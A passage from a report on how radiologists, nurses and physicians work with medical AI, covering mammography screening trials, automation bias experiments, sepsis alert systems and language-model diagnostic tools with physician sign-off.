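Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group. Of these, 53 were invasive, mostly small tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and 23 were in situ, meaning abnormal cells still confined to where they began. In situ cancers raise concern about overdiagnosis because some would never have harmed the woman. Reassuringly, both groups had the same number of low-grade in situ cancers, which are the least likely to progress.

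Radiologists recalled 83 more women in the AI group, and nearly all of that increase was in women who had cancer. Hernström and colleagues measured the 44% reduction in workload in readings and did not convert it into hours. A second reading of an obviously normal examination probably takes less time than an average reading, so the saving in hours may be smaller than 44%.

The benefit seems to have grown during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the interim figures for the first 80,033 women as 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got used to the software and perhaps came to trust it more as follow-up tests confirmed what it had flagged. Such trust helps while the software is right, but it can also lead to complacency, which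 designers using the 2000 model should consider before they choose a level.

An interval cancer is a breast cancer that screening did not detect and that is diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. Screening programmes use their rate as a measure of quality. Some are unavoidable because the tumour grew after the examination, but others were visible and the readers missed them. If removing the second reader did serious damage, we would therefore expect the interval cancer rate to rise.

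The estimated rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval is too wide to establish a reduction. The upper end of the interval was an 18% increase, so the trial met its non-inferiority criterion, which required ruling out an increase of more than 20%. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening out of those plus the interval cancers, so finding a slow-growing tumour that would have caused no symptoms for years also raises it. The rates imply 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. This difference of 11 is small compared with the 76 extra cancers found at screening in the AI group. The next screening round would presumably have found many of the other extra cancers, and some might never have caused symptoms. Results from that round would help to separate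 these two kinds of cancer.

MASAI is good evidence that the whole procedure is at least as safe as double reading in a Swedish programme with experienced readers, one make of camera and a low recall rate. It compared complete procedures, so it can't show how much of the result came from the marks, the scores or the extra-high warning. Single reading may have missed some cancers while the marks helped readers find a larger number of others. A programme that used the software only to allocate readers, without the marks, could not rely on this result.

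### A label before reading and an alert afterwards

Germany's PRAIM study kept two readers for every woman. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists read each examination independently, and if either found it suspicious, it went to a consensus conference. A radiologist could use a viewer with AI support, which had two features:

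- **Normal triaging.** The software labelled the examinations it considered clearly unsuspicious as "normal" in the worklist, where radiologists saw the label before opening the images. In the AI group 59.4% of examinations had this label.
- **The safety net.** For about 1.5% of examinations, the software's suspicion was high. The radiologist read these without any alert, and only if she called the examination unsuspicious did the viewer warn her and point to the area. She then had to accept or reject the warning.

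In the AI group, 3,959 examinations qualified for a safety-net alert. In 2,233 of them, a radiologist had found nothing and saw the alert, and in 1,077 the radiologist then changed the assessment. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that readers would otherwise have missed these cancers. That may be a slight overstatement, since the other radiologist could have found some of them independently. Nobody knows yet how many of the rejected alerts also pointed to cancers. The researchers plan two to three years of follow-up to find out.

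After adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group. More than half of the additional cancers were in situ.

This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial provides, because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and some based that choice on the AI's label. They read the examinations labelled "normal" in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. The control group therefore contained a disproportionate share of the more suspicious cases. Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their planned analysis with a weighted one, which several checks supported. Some of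 the researchers work for Vara, the company that sells the software.

The label also influenced how much attention radiologists gave an examination, although no rule required them to look less carefully. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a label nor an alert. Images that are clearly normal are quicker to read anyway, and reading times could not be measured in the control group, so it is unknown how much of the difference was due to the label.

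Among examinations that the software considered normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000) and 25 in 107,164 in the control group (2.3 per 10,000). The lower rate in the AI group is a further hint that readers may look less closely at examinations labelled normal. But the counts are very small, and the same difference would appear if radiologists who saw something odd in an examination labelled "normal" moved to their usual viewer to study it.

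This matters for a proposal that nobody should read the examinations labelled normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that readings would fall by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, while detection would still be 16.7% higher than in the control group. For more than half of the women, the decision not to recall would move from level 4 to level 7 or above, depending on whom the system informed. The calculation subtracts only the 20 cancers that readers found in examinations labelled normal. Any cancers they missed in those examinations, whether or not the label was the reason, can appear only later, as interval cancers.

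### Who judges first

MASAI and PRAIM both give radiologists some information before they read and some afterwards. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a third design, the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which radiologists did not know the AI result. Examinations above a set score went to a consensus conference even if no radiologist had flagged them.

| Study | Before the radiologist reads | After she has read |
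|---|---|---|
| MASAI | The risk score | Marks, if the score is 8 or higher |
| PRAIM | A "normal" label on some examinations | An alert, if she found nothing and the software is highly suspicious |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Nothing | High scores go to a consensus conference |

The order of reading matters because two judgements protect a patient better when they are independent. In an illustrative group of 100 cancers, the radiologist and the software each miss 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, they would be expected to miss only 4 of the same cancers. If the radiologist sees the software's result first and looks less carefully where it found nothing, she might miss 10 of the software's 20. The accuracy a vendor would report doesn't change, because the software still finds 80.

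Telling the radiologist the software's result before the reading saves time, which a warning after a complete reading can't do, and may also prevent false alarms. Hernström and colleagues call the effect of the early scores in MASAI a "beneficial bias", meant to make readers slower to recall women at low risk and quicker to recall those at high risk. Eisemann and colleagues likewise say that automation bias from the normal label may reduce unnecessary recalls. Both arguments are sound for the great majority of women, but the bias works against the few whose cancer the software has rated as harmless and who most need a sceptical reader.

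Showing a warning only after the radiologist's first reading does not guarantee that the reading is independent. In PRAIM, the radiologist could already infer from the absence of a "normal" label that the software had not cleared the examination. A reader who knows that an alert will follow if she misses something could also become less thorough. When the alert comes, she may defend the opinion she has just given.

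Outcomes so far don't show which order is best. Detection rose by 29% in MASAI but by only 4% in ScreenTrustCAD, where AI and one radiologist replaced two radiologists. Hernström and colleagues think access to the AI's information during reading might explain part of the larger gain in MASAI, but the programs also differed.

The ten levels don't capture when the radiologist sees the software's output or how it affects her reading. A suggestion is at level 4 whether she sees it before she looks at the images or after she has made her own judgement. PRAIM's label and its alert are both at level 4 for the decision to recall, but the label encourages her to spend less time looking, while the alert makes her look again. The four stages don't capture these differences either, since a radiologist can go through all of them alone before the software shows her anything, or start with its conclusion.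 A useful description of such a system has to include when the human sees each output and whether she records her own judgement first.

### Radiologists with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how strongly an AI suggestion can sway radiologists, including experienced ones. In the study, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of categories for breast findings, which helps doctors choose the next step. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

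| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group, with more than 15 years on average, gave the wrong category more than half the time. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

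These percentages can't be used to estimate how many cancers a screening programme will miss. The experiment scored whether readers chose the exact category, and a reader can choose the wrong one and still recall the right woman. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so there are no unaided readings to help separate the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of right advice. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than anyone would accept from a real product, although readers might follow a system that is rarely wrong even more readily. Only five readers were very experienced, and there was no second reader or consensus meeting to catch mistakes.

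*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) came closer to normal work. The study used a real commercial system and included double reading and consensus discussions, first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with it. Half of the cases were cancers. With AI, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. Readers who expect many cancers recall too many women. Software calibrated for ordinary screening reduced these recalls, but it also led readers to miss more cancers. Double reading and consensus discussions did not cancel out the effect, presumably because the same output influenced everyone involved.

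Cancers that the software leaves unmarked appear to be a greater danger than false marks. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. Hall (2026) reports the results for 60 mammograms in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. Where the AI had missed the cancer, median sensitivity was 71% for unaided readers and 39% for readers with AI, or about ten of the 14 cancers compared with five or six. The readers' eyes also paused on the images slightly less often. False marks did no comparable damage, and specificity in those cases was higher with AI (39%) than without it (21%). The test used one vendor's software and readers with little practice with AI, but its finding bears directly on MASAI's low-risk women, whose mammograms have no marks and only one reader.

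RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) lists Dratsch's suggested remedies, which include displaying how confident the system is, teaching users how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Taib and colleagues want developers to tune thresholds and prompts more carefully. These remedies are plausible, but the two experiments measured the bias and did not test whether any remedy reduces it. Delaying the output is the one safeguard that programmes already use on a large scale, and neither MASAI nor PRAIM compared it with showing the same output first.

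A study of trainees suggests what can be learned by recording a reader's opinion before showing them the AI output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing the AI output and gave reasons for any change. They sometimes changed the category because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI, so a resident could feel surer without having seen any new evidence.

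The editorial that accompanied the British study, which Hall summarises, recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases, because even experienced readers may not notice when an update makes it worse. Such a test checks only the software. To find out whether a radiologist has begun to rely on the AI, a programme also needs a record of her reading from before she saw its output. It can collect this in routine work only if the viewing software prompts her to enter her reading first.

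## Sepsis alerts: one decision shared among several people

In breast screening, the radiologist who sees the software's output also decides whether to recall the woman. Hospitals that use software to warn of sepsis often divide these tasks between people. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, a nurse elsewhere in the building watched the risk scores and phoned a physician in the emergency department, who decided on treatment without seeing the scores.

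### Why hospitals want an early warning

Sepsis, an abnormal inflammatory response to infection, can lead to organ failure and death. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the leading cause of death among inpatients in US hospitals. Patients do better if treatment starts early, but clinicians have no agreed way to diagnose sepsis, and experts who review the same cases often disagree. The national count is also uncertain. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites 1.7 million US hospitalisations a year, while Elish (2018) cites research that puts severe sepsis alone above 3.1 million.

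Much of the relevant information is already in the electronic record, and a program can recheck every patient each hour. A typical sepsis alert is modest automation on paper, because it suggests that a patient needs attention and clinicians decide and act. This report codes it as high for information acquisition and analysis, no higher than level 4 for the decision to treat, and manual for action, which keeps it within the 2000 model's upper bound for high-risk decisions.

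Clinicians on Duke's sepsis project thought that most treatment failures came from poor follow-up, not from failure to detect sepsis. US hospitals must report how often they complete a standard set of sepsis treatment steps, called a bundle, within three and six hours. The steps include antibiotics, a blood culture to identify the infection, and a test for lactate, which rises when the body is under severe strain. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) gives figures for 1,377 patients who developed sepsis in Duke's emergency department in six months of 2018. Within three hours, 90% had a blood culture but only 62% had antibiotics, and 51% had all three of these steps. About 9% died in hospital.

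All these figures date from before the new system. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a 2025 review, wrongly cites some of them as evidence that the system improved care.

### The nurse, the tablet and the telephone

Before Sepsis Watch, Duke tried an alert that popped up in the electronic record. It appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. Sepsis Watch, which went live in November 2018, instead sent its output to nurses on the rapid response team, who care for patients throughout the hospital. One nurse carried the Sepsis Watch tablet for each 12-hour shift, alongside her other duties.

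Sepsis Watch uses deep learning to estimate each emergency patient's risk of meeting the hospital's sepsis criteria within four hours, and updates the estimate hourly. A separate program checks every five minutes whether a patient already meets the criteria. The tablet shows patients who meet them as black cards, and those with a risk score above 60% as red cards. At that threshold, only one in five flagged patients had sepsis, so a score of 60% did not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. The developers did not try to provide explanations for the model's scores.

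The nurse had to phone the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, about every black or red card. She could not diagnose or treat sepsis herself. If the attending agreed that the patient needed treatment, the nurse moved the card to a treatment list and tracked the bundle while emergency staff carried out every step.

| Handover | What passes on | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
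| 1. Emergency staff to software | Vital signs, test results and treatments in the record | There is little data early in the visit |
| 2. Software to rapid response nurse | A coloured card | A patient with sepsis gets no red or black card |
| 3. Rapid response nurse to attending | A phone call | The attending is busy with an emergency |
| 4. Attending to residents and bedside nurse | A decision and orders | The team is spread around the department |
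| 5. Rapid response nurse to bedside nurse | A reminder of unfinished items | Nobody has given an antibiotic that the attending ordered |
| 6. Emergency department to ward | A note in the record | The ward overlooks the remaining steps |

The bedside nurse gives the antibiotic after the fourth handover, or after the fifth if she needs a reminder. The process originally had one more handover, because the rapid response nurse called a charge nurse, who coordinated patient intake and was supposed to pass the message on. The team soon had the rapid response nurse call the bedside nurse directly.

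Each handover takes time. Some nurses felt uncomfortable judging a patient from a nearly empty record and waited for more results before calling a physician. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that it could take an hour or two to reach a physician who was busy with a resuscitation. Half of Duke's emergency sepsis patients met the criteria within two hours of arriving, so a delay that long could use up all the advance warning an alert gave.

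Some patients also miss timely treatment because of handovers. The next table gives illustrative numbers for 100 patients with sepsis whose physicians have not yet suspected it. In the first row, the software flags 80% of the patients, the nurse reaches the attending in time for 90% of those, the attending agrees in 75% of the calls, and 90% of the patients she agrees to treat get antibiotics on time.

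| Arrangement | Flagged | Attending reached in time | Attending agrees | Antibiotic on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 72 | 54 | 49 |
| Software flags 90% | 90 | 81 | 61 | 55 |
| Attending agrees in 90% of calls | 80 | 72 | 65 | 58 |

Here, a more persuasive phone call to the attending helps more patients than a more sensitive model. But if she agreed more often, she would also treat more people without sepsis, so the call has to help her tell which patients have it.

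### How nurses made the score usable

Rapid response nurses had rarely dealt with emergency physicians before. In the first weeks, some physicians didn't know who was calling or why, and some feared a malpractice suit if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, describe the nurses' response as repair work because the new system had disrupted working relationships that had to be restored before the system could function. They found that this work was often hidden and undervalued.

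Nurses grouped several patients from one area of the department into a single call, avoided calling during shift changes, and asked physicians whether it was a good time to talk. They also began reading the patient's full record before calling, which the designers had not planned. A nurse who had read the record could mention the patient's cough and the lactate test already under way, then ask whether the physician was considering sepsis. The physician heard the score as one part of a colleague's summary of the case.

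Physicians still found the calls disruptive, especially when they learned nothing new. One complained that ordering blood cultures reliably led to a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. This is plausible because the model's inputs include tests and treatments that clinicians order when they suspect infection. An alert can therefore reflect a physician's own suspicion but look like new evidence. The team later stopped requiring calls about patients whose physicians had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treating it. Even so, physicians preferred a human caller to pop-ups, which they were more likely to ignore.

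The nurses' contribution makes Sepsis Watch hard to evaluate. Hospital managers reported a dramatic improvement in care, but according to Royer's (2020) summary of the report, Elish and Watkins wondered whether the nurses' calls had helped by keeping sepsis in physicians' minds, regardless of what the app showed. A hospital could test this by having nurses make the same number of calls about patients chosen by a simple rule and comparing the results. A 2025 external validation tested the Sepsis Watch model on 205,005 encounters at Summa Health, another health system. Such a test can show whether the model's scores transfer to other emergency departments, but it can't show whether the nurses' work would be as effective there.

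### Level 4 for whom?

The ten-level scale describes what a computer does and what it leaves to "the human", but at Duke no single person filled that role. The rapid response nurse saw the suggestion on the Sepsis Watch screen but couldn't examine the patient and had no authority to accept the suggestion. The attending could do both but never saw the screen, and when she asked why the score was high, the nurse often couldn't tell her.

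This division affects which errors people catch. An attending can recognise a false alarm because she has the patient in front of her. If she wrongly dismisses a true alarm, the other people involved are much less likely to catch the mistake. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that she did not argue with physicians who weren't worried about sepsis, since they knew the patient and she was looking at a computer screen. Her deference is reasonable, but it means that involving a second professional does not add an independent judgement.

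Missed cases are even harder to catch. One physician recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch. Another said that expecting the calls had made her more alert to sepsis. Expecting calls could also lead a physician to assume that a patient doesn't have sepsis when no call comes, although the interviews don't show that this happened.

An alert can also become more binding as it moves down a hierarchy. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a nurse at a Nevada hospital who was listening to an ambulance crew's report on an elderly woman when a sepsis flag appeared. The flag was a suggestion to the charge nurse, who responded by instructing the bedside nurse to put the patient in a room immediately.

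To code such a system usefully, a designer has to name the person as well as the decision. The designer can then answer the 2000 model's questions about workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill separately for the nurse with the tablet, the attending and the bedside nurse. Sepsis Watch spared physicians a stream of pop-ups partly by giving nurses more work, which a workload survey of physicians alone would not measure.

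### Why most alerts are false

The positive predictive value of an alert is the share of flagged patients who really have, or will develop, the condition. It depends on how common the condition is as well as on the software:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose an alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and a hospital uses it in three groups of 1,000 patients.

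| Patients with sepsis | True alerts | Missed cases | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (20%) | 160 | 40 | 80 | 67% |
| 50 (5%) | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 (1%) | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7% |

The software is equally good in every row. In the last row, about 12 of every 13 alerts are false because the 990 patients without sepsis trigger many more false alerts than the 10 patients with sepsis can trigger correct ones.

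Parasuraman and colleagues warned that false alarms would cause disuse, and Duke's cancelled pop-ups are an example. When staff ignore most alerts, a vendor's reported sensitivity no longer shows how well patients are protected.

Sepsis Watch also had a low positive predictive value, 20%, so five or six of the roughly seven high-risk patients it flagged on an average day would have been false alarms. The number was manageable because the team had set the alert threshold to suit one nurse's capacity, at no more than four high-risk alerts an hour.

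### The Epic Sepsis Model, old and new

Most hospitals do not build their own sepsis model. Epic, a large supplier of electronic records, released one in 2018 that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published an external validation, a test independent of the company, covering 38,455 hospitalisations. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, gives their main results.

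The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Sensitivity was 33%, specificity 83% and positive predictive value 12%. These figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 hospitalisations involved sepsis. The model would have flagged 22 of them, missed 44 and raised false alarms for about 159 other patients.

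Some of the model's apparent skill also came from clinicians. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall. This fell to 63% when researchers used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* (2026) describes doctors ignoring the alerts and hospitals switching them off.

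Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past data. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 health care organisations still had the first. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. They set each version's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

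| Measure | Version 1, 2021 study | Version 1, 2026 study | Version 2, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 33% | 60% (set) | 60% (set) |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version is clearly better. It loses little accuracy when only scores from before the clinician's first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture are counted, so it depends less than the old one on what clinicians already suspect. But at least 74% of flagged patients still did not have sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across health systems, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or send its staff far too many alerts.

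The 60% figure also excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on scores at that point. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they are counted as missed, the model warned of about 42% of cases there.

Even a positive predictive value of 26% understates the burden on staff, because it counts each hospital stay once. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. Wong and colleagues also counted individual scores, and found that staff would have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. A smaller validation, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), found an AUC of 0.86 per hospital stay but 0.62 per prediction,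 with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours after the first would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but would not make the remaining ones more accurate.

### What a prompt response is worth

Studies of prediction don't show whether an alert helps patients. The best-known study of whether one does evaluated TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System developed at Johns Hopkins. Adams and colleagues (2022) followed its use at five hospitals, where it monitored more than 590,000 encounters. Their main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the other patients, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

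*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, takes this to demonstrate that acting on the alerts reduced deaths. The study's design doesn't support so firm a conclusion, because all the patients compared had an alert, and clinicians' circumstances and judgement determined who got a prompt response. Clinicians may have responded faster on quiet shifts, or to patients whose sepsis was easy to recognise and treat.

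A hypothetical example shows how this could produce the same result even if faster responses had no benefit. Of 1,000 patients with alerts, 500 have straightforward sepsis and a 10% risk of death, and 500 have a confusing illness and a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the alerts in the first group and 50% in the second. Among the 650 patients with prompt confirmation, 90 die (13.8%). Among the other 350, 60 die (17.1%). The difference is 3.3 percentage points, although response time did not affect anyone's survival. Adams and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences between patients, which makes an error of this size less likely, but they could not adjust for unrecorded ones.

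The study also can't show what would have happened without TREWS. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that at one hospital TREWS replaced an older pop-up that used fixed rules. Even a simple before-and-after comparison there would therefore have measured the change from one alert to another. The results don't establish that TREWS predicts sepsis better than Epic's model either, because the two evaluations measured different things.

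*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024), a before-and-after study in two emergency departments, reports that completion of the treatment bundle rose by 5.0 percentage points and in-hospital sepsis deaths fell by 1.9 points after the model was introduced, although other changes over the same months could have contributed. Nurses reported telling a physician or other prescriber of their concern in about 55% of cases, and patients in those cases got antibiotics sooner. That fits the idea that the handover matters, but nurses may also have been quicker to report the patients who looked most ill.

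Randomised evidence is scarcer. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review from August 2025, found that only three of its 11 studies measured effects on care or patients in practice, and only one of those was randomised. In that single-centre trial in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. The 2026 validation of Epic's second version was not designed to measure that version's effect on deaths.

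Faster antibiotics help only if the right patients get them. A department could shorten its time to antibiotics by immediately treating every flagged patient, including the large majority who don't have sepsis. Duke's evaluation plan for Sepsis Watch therefore included measures of overtreatment as well as bundle completion, deaths and length of stay.

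## Language models that draft and physicians who sign

Duke's sepsis software left a physician to examine the patient and choose the treatment. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text, can take over much more of the work. It can question the patient, summarise her answers, propose a diagnosis and write the message telling her what to do next. The physician may only have to read the result and sign it.

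A physician's signature establishes who is responsible for a draft, but it works as oversight only if she would notice a bad draft and change it. That depends on what she can see, how much time she has, and whether she has formed her own view.

### An interviewer that may not give advice

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is a language-model system that holds diagnostic conversations with patients. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version called guardrailed AMIE, which interviews patients but may not give them individual medical advice. They define individual medical advice as a diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or test results, or a recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a drug, test or referral.

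The software interviews the patient through typed messages. It first takes a general history, then asks questions that help it choose between possible diagnoses. At the end it summarises what it has learned, invites corrections, and tells the patient that a physician will receive the transcript. A separate component checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains advice.

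Another component then writes a SOAP note, which has four standard parts: what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and findings (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). It also drafts a message to the patient. In the pre-approval step, which can happen hours after the interview, a physician opens the case on a screen that shows the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. She can edit the note and the message, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

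The coding below is this report's own.

| Stage | What the software does | What the physician does | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Chooses the questions and records the answers | Can read the transcript | High |
| Information analysis | Summarises the case and ranks possible diagnoses | Can edit both | High |
| Decision selection (what should the patient be told?) | Drafts one diagnosis and plan | Edits and approves, or asks for a follow-up | Level 5 |
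| Action implementation | Delivers the approved message | Leaves delivery to the software; someone still has to carry out the plan | Partly automated |

The message is at level 5, but the decision about what to ask in the interview is at level 7, because nobody approves the questions and the physician learns of them only from the transcript. She can correct a poor conclusion on the screen, but if the software never asked about chest pain, she has to contact the patient to find out whether they had any.

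### Sixty simulated consultations

Vedadi and colleagues hired actors to play patients in 60 scenarios with known diagnoses. Each actor went through the same scenario three times, once with guardrailed AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The 20 physicians and 20 other clinicians also had to withhold advice and write a note and a message. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the results without knowing whether a person or software had done the interview. Independent physicians then rated the cases.

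| Outcome | Guardrailed AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Warning symptoms covered, out of ten per scenario | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Top diagnosis correct, by automated rating | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
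| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

The software did best on most measures, but the study's rules suited it. Physicians learn to link questions to a diagnosis and normally tell the patient what they think. These clinicians had to interview by text without sharing their opinion, and nobody had trained them to do that. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the results to judge how clinicians perform in ordinary practice.

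The study is more informative about the reviewing physician's sign-off, because the raters saw each note before and after she edited it. Her edits improved the diagnoses in 4 of the 60 AMIE cases and worsened them in 13. They improved the diagnoses in 12 of the early-career physicians' cases. Part of this difference may be regression to the mean, since a good draft has more room to get worse than a poor one. In the management plans, her edits tended to worsen AMIE's choice of tests and improve its follow-up arrangements. The raters considered her final decision appropriate in half of the AMIE cases. In 43.3% they thought she had not edited the message properly, and in the rest they found too little information.

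Some of these verdicts may reflect disagreement between physicians about what a good note looks like. The reviewers had no real clinic in mind, and some edited for billing or for other colleagues. They also did useful work that a diagnosis score doesn't measure, such as correcting details the software had invented. Still, the study gives no evidence that review improved the diagnoses. It is also too small to show whether physicians would stop a rare but dangerous plan, which is a main reason for pre-approval. If one draft in 200 were dangerous, 60 cases would probably contain none.

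Reviewing an AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than conducting a full consultation by text. The consultation times came from an earlier study, and typed consultations may well take longer than spoken ones, so the time saved in a real clinic is uncertain. AMIE's cases took slightly longer to review than the human clinicians' cases, probably because its notes were much longer. A longer note adds almost no work for the software but gives the physician more to read. Reviewers interviewed afterwards described the editing as mentally demanding.

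Actors following a script are also easier to interview than people who are frightened, vague or unused to typing. The reviewers did not know which notes came from software, so the study can't show whether physicians who do know would check more or less carefully.

### A hundred real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of AMIE with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with an urgent care appointment chatted with the software up to five days beforehand. A physician watched each conversation live, ready to stop it if the patient was at risk or in distress, and spoke to the patient afterwards to correct any errors. No physician had to stop a conversation. The patient's own clinician received the transcript and a summary before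 the visit.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, taken from the patient's chart eight weeks later, in 90% of cases. The final diagnosis was among its first three in 75%. Raters who did not know the source found no significant difference in overall quality between AMIE's diagnoses and the clinicians'. The clinicians' management plans were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's. However, the clinicians could read AMIE's list before the visit, so it may have influenced their diagnoses and the chart.

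These results make it more plausible that the software can interview real patients, at least those who speak English, use a computer and have a single complaint that is neither psychiatric nor an emergency. The study didn't test physician sign-off, because this version told patients about possible diagnoses during the chat, and a clinician then saw every patient and made her own decisions. A physician also supervised each whole conversation live, which takes time that later sign-off is meant to save. The study had no comparison group without AMIE.

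### A second opinion that comes after the first

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, reverses the order. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. They take the history, examine the patient and enter their findings and decisions in the electronic record. Whenever a clinician leaves an important field, such as diagnosis or medication, a program called AI Consult sends what she has written to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and returns one of three signals:

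- **Green:** no concern, shown as a tick.
- **Yellow:** a moderate concern, which she can open or ignore.
- **Red:** a possible safety problem, which she must read and acknowledge before continuing.

The clinician can keep her decision even after a red alert. AI Consult is at level 4 in this report's coding when it suggests a change, because the clinician has to make that change herself.

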